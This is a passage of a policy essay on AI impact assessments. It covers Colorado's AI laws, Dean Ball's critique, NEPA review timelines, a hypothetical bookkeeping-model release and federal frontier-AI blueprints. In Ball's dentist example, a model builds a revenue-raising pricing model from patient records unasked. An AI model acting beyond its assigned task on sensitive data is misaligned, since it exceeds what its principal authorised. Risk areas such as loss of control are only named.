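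No business ever had to write one of these assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, and they deadlocked repeatedly over changes, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Legislators eventually adopted most of a working group's plan, and Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect.

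Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the impact assessment and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. From January 1, 2027, a business must instead tell people that it uses automated technology in decisions the law covers. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell business customers about known limitations and harmful uses.

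In terms of the three tests, Colorado replaced a duty to assess effects beforehand with something closer to a remedy afterward. Each of the 20,000 borrowers rejected by all five lenders could ask each lender for an explanation and a human review. But none would learn about the others, and nobody would have to look for this pattern of rejections before the lenders started using their models.

Even the narrower law may take a while to have any effect. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the original act, and a court order in that case also covers the replacement. The order bars the Attorney General from enforcing the law until 14 days after the judge rules on a motion xAI has not yet filed, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Colorado adopted its final rules in late November, which gave xAI 28 days to file, though it may choose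 not to, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

Colorado's experience is therefore evidence about the politics of impact assessments, not about whether they work. Its legislators could not keep even a duty that covered one harm that was already illegal, which is discouraging for proposals to add job losses or false beliefs.

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, criticized Colorado's 2024 law and similar bills in other states in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*. He thinks assessments can make sense for software that does one thing, such as a simple model that a bank might train on its past loans to predict who will repay. Past discrimination may have distorted those records, since until 1974 American banks could refuse to lend to a woman without a male co-signer. Installing the software is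 already slow and expensive, so an assessment won't add much delay or expense, and the bank is used to being regulated.

Ball then imagines a dentist who gives a general-purpose model some invoices and forms. Within a minute, the model has completed the forms and designed a system that could cut the practice's paperwork time by 80%. Unasked, it has also built a pricing model from patient records that it predicts will raise revenue by 11% to 14%. His argument proceeds as follows:

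1. The law covers AI that affects the cost or terms of health care for a protected group, even by accident. The new system might do that, so the dentist has to write an assessment.
2. The assessment must state the model's purpose and intended uses. The dentist doesn't know these yet and can't easily check the work of what looks like an expert in economics, statistics and law.
3. The dentist could learn by using the model in the practice, but first has to write a report on how the practice will use it. Ball calls this a Catch-22.
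4. The dentist could ask the model to write the report, but the report might itself affect patients and so need its own assessment.
5. Hundreds of thousands of businesses would face the same problem. Managers would centralize decisions about AI, monitor employees' use of it and keep to outdated plans, so its benefits would spread slowly.

Ball would exempt generative foundation models completely and limit the definition of discrimination to intentional discrimination.

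The 2024 act would have required less of the dentist than this suggests. It excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, so the dentist could probably have automated the invoices without an assessment. Trying the model on made-up patient records would not have affected any patient's care or prices. An assessment only had to contain what the business reasonably knew or could find out. The act also exempted most businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees if they didn't train the system on their own data.

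That exemption would probably not have covered the pricing model, which the AI built from the practice's own records. But the pricing model is much like the bank's loan software, in that it has one job and the records behind it may reflect past unfairness. The dentist could assess it without predicting everything else the general-purpose model might do. A commenter on Ball's post replied more bluntly that it is irresponsible to change a business that much without understanding the system.

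Ball's argument is stronger for a large company whose employees use one chatbot for hundreds of purposes, a few of which affect hiring or pay. Colorado's new law partly reflects this argument. It excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for the decisions the law covers and their terms of use prohibit using them for such decisions.

His point that nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses in advance also applies to developers, and it is a serious problem for any assessment that goes through uses one at a time. His worry about the number of reports doesn't apply, because a duty on large frontier developers would bind only a handful of companies with specialist staff. An assessment could also start from what a model can do, since developers already test whether models can help with pathogens without knowing who might ask.

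*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law regulate large AI developers as companies, with less emphasis on particular models or uses. It describes helping the public and policymakers understand the risks as "arguably the chief task, at least for now". The proposal covers only new and dangerous abilities, such as autonomous crime or help with biological weapons, so it doesn't endorse a wider assessment, but the same reasoning about public understanding could apply to AI's effect on jobs.

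### Four years for a study, four months for a model

The usual practical objection to NEPA-style review is that it takes too long. In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality reported on 1,276 environmental impact statements (EISs) that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. They took an average of 4.5 years from the notice announcing a study to the final decision, with a median of 3.5 years, and a quarter took more than six years. The Council also reported that final EISs published from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447.

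As an example of how quickly AI models change, Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024 and matched it in mathematics and coding a few months later with the much smaller o3-mini. In 2026 the leading developers were still replacing their best models every few months. A developer that releases a new model every four months will release ten more before a study of median length is finished, and six more even if the study meets the two-year limit that Congress set in 2023.

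These figures probably overstate how long the analysis itself takes, because they include time a sponsor spends redesigning a project or looking for money. The council has estimated that about 95% of federal decisions go through as categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% need an EIS. A law on AI could similarly exempt minor updates and require a study only when a model's abilities improve substantially.

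Cost is a smaller obstacle than time. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Energy Department had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per EIS, which is less than 0.3% of yearly revenue for a developer at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. The average was $6.6 million because a few studies were very expensive.

### Scoping a hypothetical release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can keep a small company's accounts without supervision. The developer expects 20,000 firms to buy access in the first year and millions of people to use the model as a chatbot. Suppose Congress has applied NEPA's 1978 categories to model releases and dropped the requirement of a physical change.

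The 1978 NEPA regulations define direct effects as those that occur at the same time and place as the action, which is hard to apply to a model that runs in several data centres and answers people all over the world. The closest equivalents are the resources the model uses and the answers it gives while it is running. What users do with those answers is an indirect effect, and cumulative effects include the contributions of other developers' models.

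| Effect | 1978 category | Who could best forecast it | Confidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water used to run the model | Direct | The developer and its data-centre suppliers | Fairly high |
| Errors in customers' accounts | Direct | The developer, by testing | Moderate, since customers' records vary |
| Criminals using the model for fraud | Indirect | The developer for the model's ability, police and banks for how often criminals use it | Moderate for ability, low for losses |
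| Junior bookkeeping posts that firms leave unfilled | Indirect | The developer together with the Labor Department | Low |
| Voters who change their minds after talking to the model | Indirect | The developer, by experiment | Moderate for one conversation, low for an election |
| The same borrowers rejected by five lenders | Cumulative | A public body that can test all five models | Moderate |
| Writing and ideas becoming more alike | Cumulative | Independent researchers | Low |
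| Governments needing fewer officials | Cumulative | A public body with information from every agency | Very low |

The forecast of unfilled posts is uncertain because the developer knows only the number of customers, 20,000 firms, with any confidence. If between 5% and 30% of them each leave one junior post unfilled, the model is associated with 1,000 to 6,000 lost openings. But perhaps 80% of the firms that leave a post unfilled would otherwise have bought a competitor's model and done the same thing, in which case the release itself accounts for only 200 to 1,200. The highest estimate is 30 times the lowest.

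The study would also have to compare alternatives, such as delaying the release, offering the model to fewer customers, or requiring a person to approve each entry in the accounts. If the developer did not release the model, most customers would buy from competitors, so cumulative effects matter here. If five developers released similar models to similar numbers of firms, each of their studies would have to consider a combined 5,000 to 30,000 unfilled posts.

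This rough estimate would still help a state college decide how many bookkeepers to train. It would be much less useful as a reason to stop any one release, because the range is wide and each model's share may be small.

### Three ways to organize the work

A law could require an assessment for each release, a single study of frontier AI by a public body, or monitoring after release.

An assessment for each release is best for effects that a developer can measure by testing the model. Tests of bookkeeping ability, persuasion and bias would take weeks, so developers could run them for each new model.

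Deciding what counts as a release is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model performs better on many tasks when it has more computing time for each question or when a developer connects it to other software. Either change could make a product much more capable without new training. A threshold based on training compute also raises questions such as whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to produce synthetic training data. Assessing each release separately would also leave out cumulative effects, as in the example of the twenty plants on the salmon river, unless every assessment included the other models.

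A study by a public body could add up the effects of all the models, as the breeder reactor study was meant to do for a whole technology. Senator Markey's bill would do this for AI's environmental effects, and Congress could extend the study to jobs, public knowledge and concentration of power. The 1978 rules allowed agencies to write one broad statement and then shorter ones that referred back to it. A developer could likewise write a short statement that refers back to the public study. If the public study had assumed that models could do 30% of a bookkeeper's tasks and a new model could do 60%, the developer would report the change without studying the whole labour market.

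The public body would need data from the companies, which could release models without waiting for its findings. Its long-range forecasts could also be badly wrong, as forecasts for breeder reactors were. A president who disliked its conclusions could weaken it, much as the second Trump administration withdrew NEPA's common rules.

Monitoring after release avoids much of Ball's objection, because developers can observe how people use a model instead of guessing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes two forms of it. Developers would publish regular risk reports on models already in use. They would also give the government confidential quarterly figures on how far AI has automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days. Congress could require similar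 reports on which occupations' tasks customers hand over to a model.

Monitoring comes too late to prevent an engineered pandemic. It may also come too late for gradual harms such as job losses, since a firm that has reorganized around software is unlikely to restore its junior positions. Monitoring works poorly for open-weight models, because developers can't see how people use them.

The best form of assessment depends on the effect. A short test before release works well for persuasion, while job losses need both monitoring and a public study. Concentration of political power is the hardest to assess, because only a public study could add up what many agencies and companies are doing, and the people gaining power may control the study. A workable law would probably combine a short list of published measurements for each major model with a public study every year or two that puts the results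 together.

### Which harms the federal blueprints count

The main blueprints for a federal law cover a shorter list of harms than any of these designs could handle. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint OpenAI published on June 2, 2026 has four main concerns: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan notes that it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, labour displacement and consumer harms. Khan considers the narrow scope defensible, because catastrophe is most likely in the areas it covers, but also convenient for OpenAI, because it shifts the burden from developers to government.

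The common argument that a narrow list covers harms developers can test for is a weak defence of OpenAI's list. Khan points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, and OpenAI proposes that a federal agency develop the methods later. If Congress can require assessment of those risks before the methods exist, missing methods are not a good enough reason to leave out job losses. A better reason would be that loss of control could be much worse than job losses and harder to reverse.

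ARI's list has five areas: weapons, including explosives; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. Neither OpenAI's list nor the state laws include manipulation. ARI emphasizes large influence operations, "particularly those directed by foreign states", so its list would clearly cover a foreign government that used a model to message 200,000 American voters. It might also cover a domestic party that did the same, if its messages were manipulative. ARI leaves out job losses, gradual changes in what people know, and concentration of power, though its reports on automated research might give the government early warning that one company was pulling far ahead.

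Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan leaves a full analysis of it to a later paper but says it differs from OpenAI's mainly in letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A short list of harms is much easier to justify for a power like that, or for the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, than for a duty to publish.

ARI's blueprint would let a regulator add new areas of risk but not remove the original five. ARI chose those areas for their direct relevance to public safety or national security, so a regulator could make a reasonable case for adding AI systems secretly loyal to one person. Job losses would be much harder to add on those grounds, even though a developer can test its model on a bookkeeper's tasks more easily than it can test for loss of control.
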